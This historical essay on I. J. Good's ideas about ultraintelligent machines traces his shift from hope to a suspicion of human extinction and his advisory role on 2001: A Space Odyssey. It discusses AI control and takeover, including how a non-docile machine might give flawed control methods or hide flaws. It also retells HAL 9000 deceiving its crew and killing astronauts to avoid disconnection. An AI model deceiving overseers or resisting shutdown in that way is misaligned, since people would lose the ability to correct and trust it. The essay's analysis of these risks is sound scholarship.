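# I. J. Good's later fear that intelligent machines would cause human extinction

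## Who I. J. Good was and what he is said to have changed his mind about

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician. During the Second World War he broke German ciphers alongside the mathematician Alan Turing, and he later did much to revive Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a measure of belief. Writers on artificial intelligence know him mainly for the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become better than people at designing machines and their abilities may then far exceed ours.

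*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good used "ultraintelligent" to mean far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography, in the third person, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In it he repeated the sentence and added that he "now suspects" the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

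In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes the 1998 note and treats it as a late reversal by a man he had always considered an optimist. But Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that such machines might bring either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. So Good may have come to give more weight to a danger he had seen all along, rather than reversing his view.

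### From Bletchley Park to Virginia

Good was born Isidore Jacob Gudak in London on 9 December 1916, to Jewish immigrants from the Russian Empire. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. On 27 May of that year he reported to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and joined Hut 8, where Turing led the attack on the German navy's Enigma cipher. In 1943 he moved to a section under the mathematician Max Newman, which used machines against a German teleprinter cipher. Tom Flowers and other engineers at the Dollis Hill Research Station built Colossus, an electronic computer, for that work. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists Good as one of seven people who helped to design the Mark II version. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he told the statistician David Banks that he and Turing had also talked about machine intelligence and automatic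 chess. He had been interested in thinking machines for well over a decade when he first wrote about an intelligence explosion.

Barrat suggests that Good's work with Colossus led him to the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, since a machine had helped to save Britain and a much cleverer one might save everybody. Barrat concedes that the path from Bletchley to the intelligence explosion was indirect. His account is a conjecture about Good's motives, and Good himself named a different prompt, which came out of a brief job in America in the late 1950s.

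Before that he spent three years at Manchester University (1945–48), where Newman wanted to build a general-purpose computer, and eleven at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency (1948–59). He told Banks that he left Manchester because he did not much like lecturing, a publisher had turned down his first book, and "the Cold War was heating up". He then worked at the Admiralty Research Laboratory (1959–62) and as a consultant with the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States (1962–64). He had therefore worked mostly on intelligence and defence for the sixteen years before the 1965 article, which is relevant because the 1998 note attributes the old sentence to the Cold War. It is hard to know how far those jobs shaped his view of machines, since he preferred not to discuss GCHQ at all and would discuss only a little of his American defence work.

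IBM hired Good as a consultant in America for a few weeks in 1958/59 and asked him, among other things, to evaluate the Perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed it to learn to sort patterns by strengthening the connections behind correct answers. Good was not greatly impressed with the evidence. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about the device, and it was hard to tell from the publications what the experiments had shown. Good listed the choice of a good name as the first contribution. Even so, he told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, on how groups of nerve cells might store ideas, "provoked" him to write the 1965 article. He also told Banks that he thought neural networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

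When the article came out, he held a fellowship shared by Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, which ran from 1964 to 1967. In the same decade he advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In July 1967 he moved to Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now usually called Virginia Tech, as a research professor of statistics, and he stayed for the rest of his life. He retired in 1994 but kept his office. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam*, he died in Radford, Virginia, on 5 April 2009, at the age of 92.

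Good lived for about eleven years after writing the note. In 2005, Virginia Tech reissued the opening of his 1965 article as a technical report, with the word "survival" unchanged. The reprint is poor evidence of what Good believed in 2005, so it does not show that he had retracted the note.

### The ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers usually call this "superintelligence". The machine has to be far better than the best human at everything people use their minds for, so a program that beats everyone only at chess or only at mathematics does not meet the definition.

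The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in *Technological Singularity*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity will be better than people at designing machines. The machines it designs can then design even better ones, and before long human intelligence is "left far behind".

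Good's definition already implies a better designer, but an explosion also requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for the process to accelerate rather than fade after a few rounds. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and in this passage he gave no separate argument about the size or speed of the gains.

Good's explanation of how the first ultraintelligent machine would come about was partly economic. Another computing pioneer, B. V. Bowden, had remarked that nobody would bother to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that an artificial mind of average intelligence would be uneconomical. But in a passage that Barrat reproduces, he replied that if people could build one at all, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent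 one for twice the cost. On this view, people would have little reason to stop at human-level intelligence.

In the 1959 version, the first machine did not have to surpass people at everything. Good supposed only a "good enough" machine, costing perhaps $100 million, which its owners could use to design a better one. He also expected the change to be abrupt, with a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

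Both versions of the argument leave open whether an intelligence explosion would save humanity or destroy it. Good addressed that question separately: in 1959 he asked that people give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and in 1965 he included the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

In 1998, Good changed his view of what would follow from building an ultraintelligent machine, but he still expected one to be built. His fear of extinction would make little sense otherwise. His assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, which, taken literally, would mean he no longer expected an explosion at all.

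Someone could believe both sentences and be gloomy about the future whether or not the machine is built. If survival depends on the machine, people are unlikely to last without it, but they may not last with it either, just as a patient may need an operation that is itself likely to be fatal. In 1998, however, Good proposed replacing one word with the other, which suggests that he had lost confidence in the old hope and also had a new worry.

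### Belief as a matter of degree

The verb in the 1998 note needs careful reading, because Good spent his career studying how strongly to believe things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that a Bayesian applies the laws of probability to degrees of belief. A person may give a hypothesis a probability of 5 per cent, or 60, and should revise that figure as evidence comes in.

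The rule for moving it is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when written with odds:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. At Bletchley, Turing's team used the logarithm of this factor, which Good later called the "weight of evidence", so that they could combine many small clues to a cipher setting by adding instead of multiplying. They measured it in decibans (ten times the logarithm to base 10), and Good saved much clerical time by persuading them to round to the nearest half-deciban.

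An invented example shows how this applies to the two sentences. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that ultraintelligent machines would cause human extinction, which is odds of 1 to 9. The person then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength makes them 9 to 9, an even chance. Each piece is worth a little under 5 decibans. The person has gone from thinking extinction unlikely to thinking it as likely as not, without discovering a danger they had previously denied. An observer who saw only the first and last statements might well call this a reversal.

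Under Bayes' theorem, if the old odds are zero, the new odds are zero whatever the evidence. Good's friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat that Good, an atheist, had late in life raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1. Since the theorem cannot produce that change, it is better understood as Good correcting his starting point so that evidence could count, and Barrat explains it in much this way. Good needed no such correction on extinction, because he had named extermination as a real possibility in 1959.

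Good defined "Bayesian" loosely. In *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, a letter to a statistical journal, Good (1971) wrote that Bayesians usually find it meaningful to speak of the probability of a hypothesis and make some attempt to keep their judgments consistent. He then listed eleven points on which they could differ, multiplied the options to reach the number in his title, and gave his own position as the code "abcbcbccaca". The third letter means that he regarded many judgments of probability as rough comparisons, for which people often assume exact figures only for simplicity, so the word "suspects" need not reflect a precise probability. The fifth letter means that he brought in utilities, the values placed on outcomes, separately from probabilities, so for him how likely extinction was and how bad it would be were separate questions.

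Good told Banks that "most things are a matter of degree," and he talked about machines this way too. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, or about 13 to 30 years, and he put the odds that someone would develop one within the following century at better than even. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before the year 2000.

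Against that background, the opening sentence of Good's 1965 article looks out of character, because it has no "probably", although he hedged other claims in the same article. The 1998 sentence is hedged with "suspects", which is too tentative to be read as a settled prediction. Going by the wording alone, he committed himself more firmly to the hope than he ever did to the fear.

### The documents

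The evidence for what Good thought, and when, is scattered over half a century. Besides the texts already mentioned, it includes a chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence in an anthology he edited in 1962, writings from 1970–71 on computers and society, and a 1982 paper on the "ethical machine". This was his term for a machine that infers consistent ethical theories from human examples and discussion and works out their consequences.

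| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Good's IBM research report on Perceptrons and other automata |
| 1962 | Good's chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence |
| 1965 | Good's article on the first ultraintelligent machine |
| 1965–68 | The film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which Good advised |
| 1970–71 | Good's writings on computers and society |
| 1982 | Good's paper on ethical machines |
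| 1996 | Banks's interview with Good, recorded in December 1993 |
| 1998 | Good's autobiographical note for the Computer Pioneer Award |
| 2013 | Barrat's book, which quotes the note |

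## What Good wrote about the danger up to 1965

The three earliest documents are the text of a lecture Good gave at IBM, a chapter in a book he edited, and the article that opens with the sentence about survival. He published all three, so they are good evidence of what he was willing to argue in front of other scientists, but weaker evidence of how worried he was. He gave odds on whether and when someone would build a very intelligent machine, but when he mentioned the danger, he did not say how likely he thought it was.

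### Utopia or extermination

Good gave the lecture on 17 December 1958 at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM printed it the following June. Nearly all of it is about nerve cells, the Perceptron and how a machine might learn. He mentions the danger only on the last page, in two short paragraphs.

Good predicted there that after the "explosion" people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result would be either a Utopia or extermination, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". He left people one task, which was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. They would presumably have to do this before the explosion, since afterwards the machines would do the designing.

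Good did not explain how to give a machine an aim, but a definition from earlier in the lecture may show what he had in mind. He described a system with an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it. The system learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. It may also learn to improve its method of changing the procedure, which Good called learning "of type II", and there can be higher types. The aim stays the same at every level, so a machine of this sort could rebuild its methods many times and still be trying to serve people.

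The definition does not guarantee that outcome, however, because it leaves open whether a machine could also alter its aim and whether it would pass the aim on to a successor it designed. Good also described an automaton that "rewards" itself whenever it finds a better way to classify its experiences, much as a child enjoys understanding things. Such a machine would have a motive unrelated to serving anybody. Good did not return to either point on the last page.

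It is also hard to say what serving people should mean. Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about the danger from intelligent machines, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. The machines in the story follow a rule to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, but they end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising people who resist. Williamson published this counterexample to Good's safeguard more than ten years before the lecture.

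Good also worried that the change would be abrupt, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size. He considered it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers, since this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt, presumably because they would encounter weaker machines first. He did not suggest that anyone slow down research on artificial intelligence.

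The rest of the lecture is cheerful. A colleague had proposed simulating the nervous systems of very simple animals, and Good said he was "rather shaken" by the thought of a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County, where the laboratory was. He then immediately considered adding more neurons so that the lobster could learn. The remark about extermination does not read as a joke like this one, but it was plainly not the lecture's main subject.

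The fear was not new. In 1951, as Muehlhauser notes, Turing had written that machines would soon outstrip us and that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The mathematician John von Neumann had said in 1949 that there was a "critical size" above which automata that build other automata could become "explosive". Good used both terms in 1958. He cited a different piece by von Neumann, so he may have taken the terms from him, but the resemblance alone does not prove it. Good added a specific mechanism, in which machines take over the design of machines, and said it could lead to either of two outcomes. Muehlhauser says the passage describes a rapid route to "dangerous machine takeover", which makes it sound darker than it is. Good named Utopia first and did not say which outcome he thought more likely.

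### Problems that come with success

In 1962 Good edited the collection *The Scientist Speculates* and contributed the chapter "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". In a passage that Barrat reproduces, he pictured the machines as advisers. They could make useful political and economic suggestions, and they "would need to do so" to make up for the problems their own existence created. The problems he named were overpopulation, because the machines would have eliminated disease, and unemployment, because the main machines would have designed efficient "low-grade robots".

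In both cases the harm comes from machines doing what people wanted. No machine in the passage is hostile or out of control. In the IBM lecture Good had listed the end of work among the results of the explosion without complaint, but here he calls it unemployment and treats it as a problem somebody has to deal with.

The word "suggestions" implies that people still make the decisions, at least formally. How much freedom they would have in practice is less clear. If machines have transformed medicine and industry, and only the machines understand the result well enough to repair it, a government that rejects their advice is left with the overpopulation and the unemployment. Good seems to have thought this tolerable, on the reasonable ground that a machine able to eliminate disease might also be able to plan for a larger population. But people who accept the first benefit will need the machines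 for the next step too.

Good made the point again in his 1965 article, but he was now more certain of the problems and a little less confident of the solutions. He wrote that the machines "will create social problems" and "might also be able to solve them".

### Whether the machine was worth building

Good based the 1965 article on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He completed a draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964, so he had more than a year to reconsider his wording.

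Barrat suggests that Good may have been thinking of the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the war in Southeast Asia in the years before he came up with the intelligence explosion. But Good had described the explosion at IBM in 1958, almost four years before the missile crisis, and had drafted the article seven months before Kennedy died. The tension of the early 1960s could at most help explain what was new in the article, the claim that human survival depends on the machine.

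Good did not defend that claim in his introduction or in the section that follows it, on the value of ultraintelligent machines. Barrat explains the claim by pointing to the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. His explanation is plausible, and in 1998 Good himself connected the claim with the Cold War. But in the section on value, the closest Good came to naming the threat was a reference to problems "created by microbes and men".

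Someone who reads only the first sentence will think Good was an optimist about the machine. In fact, each of the main hopes in those two sections has a warning to go with it:

| Subject | Hope | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | It depends on building the machine early, and the machine will give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely | Humanity may become redundant |
| Value | The machine is worth far more than any one person | The value may be negative |
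| Invention | People need never invent anything again | This holds only if the machine is docile enough to explain how to control it |
| Social problems | The machines might solve their own and older ones | The machines will create new ones |
| Public feeling | People will respect the machines and perhaps love them | People will fear them |

Good gave about as many warnings as hopes, but he made the hopes more prominent. He devoted the first sentence to a hope and put two of the most important warnings in subordinate clauses, one beginning "provided that" and the other "although". His language was also milder than in 1958, since "redundant" might mean merely that people have nothing useful left to do. But he wrote that people "will" fear the machines and only "perhaps" love them, and he insisted that these remarks seemed to him "very real and urgent". He also raised dangers to the machines,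 asking whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

The warning about value deserves a closer look, because Good attached figures to it. He took from a writer named Carter an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and he turned this into a unit, the keynes. An ultraintelligent machine must by definition be worth far more than one keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", and he thought a megakeynes, or a million keynes, might not be extravagant. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, or £100 million, to build it. Good argued that a small chance of success would justify spending that much. On his figures, the project breaks even at a chance of one in a billion:

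break-even chance = cost ÷ value = 0.001 keynes ÷ 1,000,000 keynes = 1 in 1,000,000,000

This calculation allows for the risk of spending the money on a machine that does not work, but not for the risk that the machine works and does harm, even though an uncertain sign means that it could. Good mentioned a suitable rule in the next section of the article, where he described rationality as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

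To apply the rule, let *q* be the chance that a working machine turns out well. Suppose that a good outcome is worth one megakeynes and that a bad one costs the same amount. Then, in megakeynes:

expected value of a working machine = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

If *q* is 90 per cent, the machine is worth 0.8 megakeynes, and if *q* is 50 per cent, it is worth nothing. Below 50 per cent, the project does more harm than good on average, and a better chance of getting the machine to work increases the expected net harm. If the bad outcome is ten times as bad as the good one is good, the machine is worth building only if *q* is above about 91 per cent.

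Good did not do this second calculation, and his opening sentence may explain why he felt able to recommend the machine without it. The calculation assumes that people who do not build the machine will carry on much as before. But if survival depends on the machine, humanity is lost without it, and even a small chance of a good outcome is a reason to build it. The case for building it early is weaker, because waiting would still make sense if people could use the time to make the machine safer and were unlikely to destroy themselves in the meantime.

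Good's hope in the article therefore depends heavily on the premise that humanity could not survive without the machine, which is the premise he supported least. He could have become much more pessimistic without changing his opinion of the machine, because the risk would have seemed reckless to him once he believed that humanity could survive without it.

### A machine that explains how to control itself

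The only safeguard Good named in these sections of the article was that the first machine be "docile enough to tell us" how to control it.

This is a weak safeguard because people have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They have no method of control when they switch it on, so they must rely on it already being willing to answer honestly and completely. A docile machine will, but people have the least reason to fear a machine of that kind. A machine that is not docile may refuse, or it may recommend a method that does not work.

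People could check the machine's proposed method of control before relying on it, but the method could still contain flaws that no engineer can find. By Good's definition, the machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes finding such flaws and hiding them.

In Good's defence, "docile enough" means less than complete obedience. The machine has to answer one question truthfully, and people could then use the answer to secure everything else. Checking a solution is also often easier than finding it. For example, a student can follow a proof that only a great mathematician could have discovered. If methods of control are like that, people could gain a good deal by asking the machine. Even so, somebody has to make the machine truthful on this subject first, and Good did not say how.

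Good expected the first machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. It would need ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and so that it could later teach the instructor. The comparison hints that he may have thought a good upbringing would make the machine docile, although even a strict upbringing does not always produce an obedient adult. He did not apply the comparison to control himself.

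Good's reply to Bowden, that ultraintelligence might cost only twice as much as human ability, also makes the safeguard harder to use, because builders may soon move past the human level, where people might still be able to judge a machine's advice. Good expected people and computers to work in close partnership first, with the computer doing routine calculation and the person supplying imagination. That period could have given people some practice in controlling machines, but Good valued it because he thought the feats of such partnerships by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further work.

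Good's condition applies to the first machine, but he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If the later machines work on principles that nobody can foresee, the first machine's advice on how to control it may not apply to them.

Good came close to seeing a conflict here when he discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that this difficulty could be overcome, "even if machines can be egotistical", since the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". He was treating the refusal as an obstacle to the explosion. But an egotistical machine is unlikely to be docile, a condition Good had set out only one paragraph earlier, and a machine that has changed out of all recognition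 may no longer respond to whatever kept it under control before.

Vinge objected to the idea of control more generally. In the 1993 essay excerpted in The Decoder's *The coming technological singularity*, he credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. His criticism is fair to the 1965 article, where Good stated the condition in only half a sentence, but less fair to Good's work as a whole, since he had already named the most disturbing consequence at IBM. Good also continued to look to the machine for answers, and in 1982 he suggested asking it to solve the problems of ethics.

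People who quote the passage often stop just before the condition, so many readers have never seen it. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for example, ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make". Good also left the condition out elsewhere in the article, when he forecast an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'", and added only that this would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

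## Good's work on the film 2001: A Space Odyssey

In the mid-1960s, while he was at Oxford, Good advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 murders most of its spaceship's crew. Kubrick probably wanted him because of his 1965 article on the ultraintelligent machine. The historian Paul Ceruzzi wrote in 2018 that HAL was largely Good's creation. Virginia Tech's archivists were more cautious, writing that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". If Ceruzzi is right, the film would be good evidence that Good already feared intelligent machines thirty years before he wrote the 1998 note.

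It is easy to confirm that Good took part in the production. It is much harder to find out what he told Kubrick.

### HAL's breakdown

In the film, the spaceship *Discovery* is on a mission to Jupiter, and HAL controls everything on board, including the life support of three astronauts in hibernation. The commander, David Bowman, and his deputy, Frank Poole, are awake. HAL speaks in a calm, friendly voice and beats Poole at chess.

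HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth indicates that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small craft where they think HAL cannot hear them and agree that they may have to disconnect it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is working outside the ship, switches off the life support of the three sleeping men, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and shuts down HAL's mind piece by piece while it pleads with him.

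The film only hints at a reason. Once HAL is off, Bowman sees a recorded message about the mission's real purpose, which is to follow up a signal from an alien object found on the moon. HAL had known this, but the two astronauts had not.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, gave a fuller explanation in the novel he published in July 1968. HAL's makers had built it to give accurate information, but it also had orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. *What was HAL?*, by the film scholar Nathan Abrams (2017), quotes Clarke's remark that HAL "had been living a lie". The strain caused HAL to make errors, and when the astronauts talked of disconnecting it, HAL took this as a threat to its life. The 1984 sequel film gives the same explanation. USC's *2001* quotes a scene from the sequel in which HAL's designer complains that "HAL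 was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie".

This story is relevant to the safeguards Good had proposed. HAL has roughly the aim Good wanted machines to have, to serve human beings, but it serves two groups who want different things. The astronauts need the truth, and the officials at home want to keep it from them. An instruction to serve people does not settle which people come first. Docility would not have helped much either, since HAL deceives the crew under orders. But this explanation is Clarke's, and his novel is not evidence that Good had thought of the problem.

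HAL is also far less capable than the machine Good had described. Bowman outwits it, and it never designs a better computer, so the story has no intelligence explosion. It kills four people on one ship, whereas the 1998 note is about the whole species. A person could find HAL believable and still expect machines to be good for humanity overall, or could fear extinction from machines that never have a breakdown.

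### The "mad computer expert"

On 22 September 1965, about three months before filming began, Kubrick told his associate Roger Caras in a memo that the production badly needed a computer expert to advise on dialogue and jargon for the computer scenes. He wanted someone with an eye on the future, not a "stick-in-the-mud", and asked whether IBM could assign a person from England part-time. The British Film Institute reproduces the memo in *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*.

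Good fits the description well. He lived in England, had published forecasts about intelligent machines, and had worked briefly for IBM. But the memo does not name him, and by 1965 he had a post at Oxford and was not on IBM's staff. IBM may have sent someone else, or Kubrick may have found Good another way. The memo is better evidence that Kubrick wanted help with how people would talk to and about computers. He did not ask for help with the plot.

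The timing fits Ceruzzi's claim better, because an adviser who arrived in autumn 1965 would have been there while Kubrick was changing the computer's character. In the July 1965 screenplay, the computer was called Athena, after the Greek goddess of wisdom, and was to have a woman's voice. On 4 October Kubrick told Caras that he planned to drop the name. In drafts and notes that Abrams dates to between October 1965 and February 1966, the computer is called HAL and is described with words such as "neurotic" and "hypochondriac".

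It is uncertain whether Good arrived that autumn. Banks's interview with him includes a photograph of Good at the Borehamwood studios in Hertfordshire, where Kubrick made much of the film. The caption dates it only to the film's production. Frederick Ordway, the film's scientific adviser, who had worked for NASA, stands beside Good. Douglas Trumbull, who supervised visual effects, recalled in AMC's *James Cameron's Story of Science Fiction Q&A* that Ordway put Kubrick in touch with all kinds of companies, including IBM, to help him understand where computers were going. Ordway could plausibly have brought in Good too, but a photograph of them together is weak evidence of that. It does show that Good went to the studios and met someone close to the director.

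Virginia Tech's obituary says instead that Good "went to Hollywood briefly" in 1967 to advise on scientific issues related to filming. This is probably a mistake, because Kubrick was working in England and had finished the main filming by July 1966. He spent most of the next two years on special effects and was still revising the narration in 1967, so a late consultation is possible. But Good could not have suggested the murders then, because Kubrick had already filmed the story.

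Spartacus Educational's *Jack Good* says that Kubrick employed Good because of papers such as the one on the ultraintelligent machine. This is plausible, but the page is not a strong source. It dates Good's move to the United States to 1959, eight years too early, and its section on the film cites no letter or contract.

### The interview for the prologue

Good also gave the production a filmed interview, the closest thing to a record of his advice. Kubrick had planned to open *2001* with about ten minutes of scientists and other thinkers discussing life on other worlds, so that audiences would take the subject seriously. Caras travelled round the world to film the interviews. Kubrick then cut the prologue, and the footage disappeared.

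Kubrick's assistant Anthony Frewin could not find the film of the interviews, but he found the typed transcripts and published them as a book in November 2005. In his article *2001*, published in the *Independent on Sunday* shortly before the book came out, the journalist Anthony Barnes said that the crew had interviewed 21 people in 1966. According to Barnes, Good suggested that the next stage of human evolution might be telepathic communication. Good also thought computers might have personality traits.

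Neither suggestion is a warning. HAL has a personality, and a computer with a personality could be unpleasant, but Barnes reported nothing from Good about machines harming people. This is only weak evidence that Good didn't mention the danger, because Barnes was summarising a whole book in a newspaper article and most of the interviews were about aliens.

The idea of a disturbed computer probably did not come from this interview, because Kubrick's notes on HAL begin in October 1965 and the interviews took place the following year. The film may even have influenced the interview. The blogger Matthew Hunt (2006), in *Are We Alone?*, points out that edited transcripts had already appeared in Jerome Agel's 1970 book on the making of the film. Scraps from the Loft, a film website, reprints eleven of them. Good's is not included, but two of the other interviewees talked about mental illness in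 machines, an odd topic for a discussion of extraterrestrial life unless the interviewer had asked about it.

Frederick Durant of the National Air and Space Museum said that if people built machines able to feel pain and pleasure, it was reasonable to assume that the machines might become upset or have neuroses, and that some might need rest periods. Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, suspected that the mental diseases of machines might be easier to treat than those of people. He imagined one computer acting as psychiatrist to another.

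Feinberg's remarks also came closer to Good's later fear than anything in Barnes's summary of Good. He hoped that the superintelligent machine would not "literally" be mankind's last invention, which sounds like an allusion to Good's 1965 article. He said some people worried that such machines might decide human beings were unnecessary. Feinberg did not expect this, because he thought machines had only the motives people gave them. He added that the human race might decide not to build such machines.

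By 1966 at least one person on Kubrick's list, Feinberg, had told the production about a fear that machines would get rid of people, though he did not say whose fear it was. Even if he had Good's article in mind, he went beyond it. In the article, the machine might make humanity "redundant" but does not decide to do anything about it.

### Who created HAL

The documents that Abrams quotes, together with what Kubrick's other helpers remembered, give a fair idea of who did what:

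| Contributor | Known part in HAL |
|---|---|
| Kubrick | Wrote most of the HAL material of late 1965 and early 1966; chose the final voice; spoke some of HAL's lines to the actors during filming |
| Clarke | Developed the story with Kubrick; explained in the novel how people built HAL and why it broke down |
| IBM | Supplied equipment and technical help; designed a version of Athena, which Kubrick rejected |
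| Minsky | Told Kubrick how well computers might speak by 2001 |
| Good | Visited the studios; gave the filmed interview; appears by name in the novel |

Kubrick has the strongest claim to credit for HAL. Abrams attributes a February 1966 screenplay mostly to him, although Clarke's name is also on it. In that screenplay HAL is a conscious being "capable of pain and pleasure". Good had asked in his 1965 article whether a machine could feel pain, so this might be a trace of his influence, but Durant talked about the same possibility and the idea is not an unusual one. The idea that a machine could kill was not new to Kubrick either, since his previous film, *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), ends with an automatic device destroying life on Earth.

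Kubrick was a keen chess player, and HAL's game in the film follows one that two people played in 1910. HAL's skill at chess therefore may not reflect Good's influence, even though Good was Cambridgeshire chess champion in 1939 and worked on chess programming at Oxford.

IBM clearly did not want a murderous computer. On 31 August 1966, Kubrick asked Caras whether the company knew that a main theme of the film was "a psychotic computer". Caras replied on 13 September that he had told IBM some time earlier about "the change in the script", and had just explained again that HAL causes human deaths. IBM did not object as long as nobody associated its name with the failure. Caras's wording suggests that the killings, or at least their final form, were added in a revision. He did not say who had proposed the change, but according to Abrams, Kubrick was in charge of the revisions by then.

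The computer scientist Marvin Minsky is the best guide to how Kubrick treated an expert on artificial intelligence. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, an interview recorded in January 2011, he remembered Kubrick turning up to ask about computer graphics and later inviting him to the studios. They talked a good deal, but Kubrick "didn't tell me anything about the story exactly". Kubrick asked, for example, whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said.

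Minsky was recalling events from some 45 years earlier, and Kubrick may have been more open with other people. If Kubrick treated Good the same way, though, Good would have answered questions about what future computers could do without knowing that the film's computer would kill people. That would fit the memo, in which Kubrick asked for help with dialogue and jargon.

Abrams does not mention Good, despite extensive research in the Stanley Kubrick Archive. The omission is a little surprising because much of his article is about HAL's Jewishness, and an adviser on thinking machines who played chess and was the son of Jewish immigrants would have suited his argument well. But Abrams does not mention Minsky either, so the omission does not show that Good did nothing. Still, his study is the most detailed of these accounts of HAL's origins, and it offers no support for Ceruzzi.

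The best support for Good's connection to the film comes from Clarke's novel. In a passage reproduced by the IEEE Computer Society, the narrator says that in the 1980s Minsky and Good had shown how neural networks could be "generated automatically" to suit any learning program, so that artificial brains could be grown much as a human brain develops. Clarke invented this future discovery and credited it to two living scientists. They were sensible choices, since Minsky had built an early neural network machine and Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a neural network.

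The passage describes how people became able to build HAL. It doesn't cover HAL's breakdown, which Clarke blamed on the officials who wanted secrecy. It is good evidence that Clarke knew of Good and thought him suitable to name as a founder of machine intelligence, but not that Good feared machine intelligence. The passage supports Ceruzzi if he means that Good's ideas lie behind the novel's account of HAL's brain, but if he means that Good created the character or its crimes, the evidence points to Kubrick and Clarke.

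### Good's later comments

None of these records shows that Good proposed a machine that kills its crew, or that working on the film changed his views. Good had raised the possibility of extermination more than six years before Kubrick sent his memo, though some later retellings link HAL to the 1998 note. If the film and the fear are connected, Good's writings are at least as likely to have influenced the film as the film is to have frightened Good.

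Two of his later remarks about the project survive in print, and both are light-hearted. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he wished Clarke had written "1990s" instead of "1980s" for the discovery about neural networks, though Clarke might then have had to postpone the story by ten years and call it "2011". Good was apparently objecting to the date, presumably because nobody had grown an artificial brain by the end of the 1980s. Neither remark indicates what he thought about HAL's behaviour.

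Good made the other remark in 2005, when he was 88 and Frewin's book was about to appear. He stood by what he had said in 1966 about computers having personalities. Barnes quotes his complaint that his Windows 98 computer "tells lies" and often forced him to shut it down improperly, behaviour that in a human "would be called neurotic". HAL also lies, and the word "neurotic" appears in the drafts of 1965–66, so Good may have been thinking of the film.

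Good made this joke about machines seven years after writing that he suspected they would bring extinction. People joke about things that frighten them, so the remark is no reason to think he had stopped worrying. The Independent's obituary, which mentions the film and its lethal computer, says that he mostly saw computers as "a marvellous tool" but "occasionally suspected" that they might become dangerous in the end. It does not connect this suspicion with his work for Kubrick.

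## Good's later papers on computers, society and ethical machines

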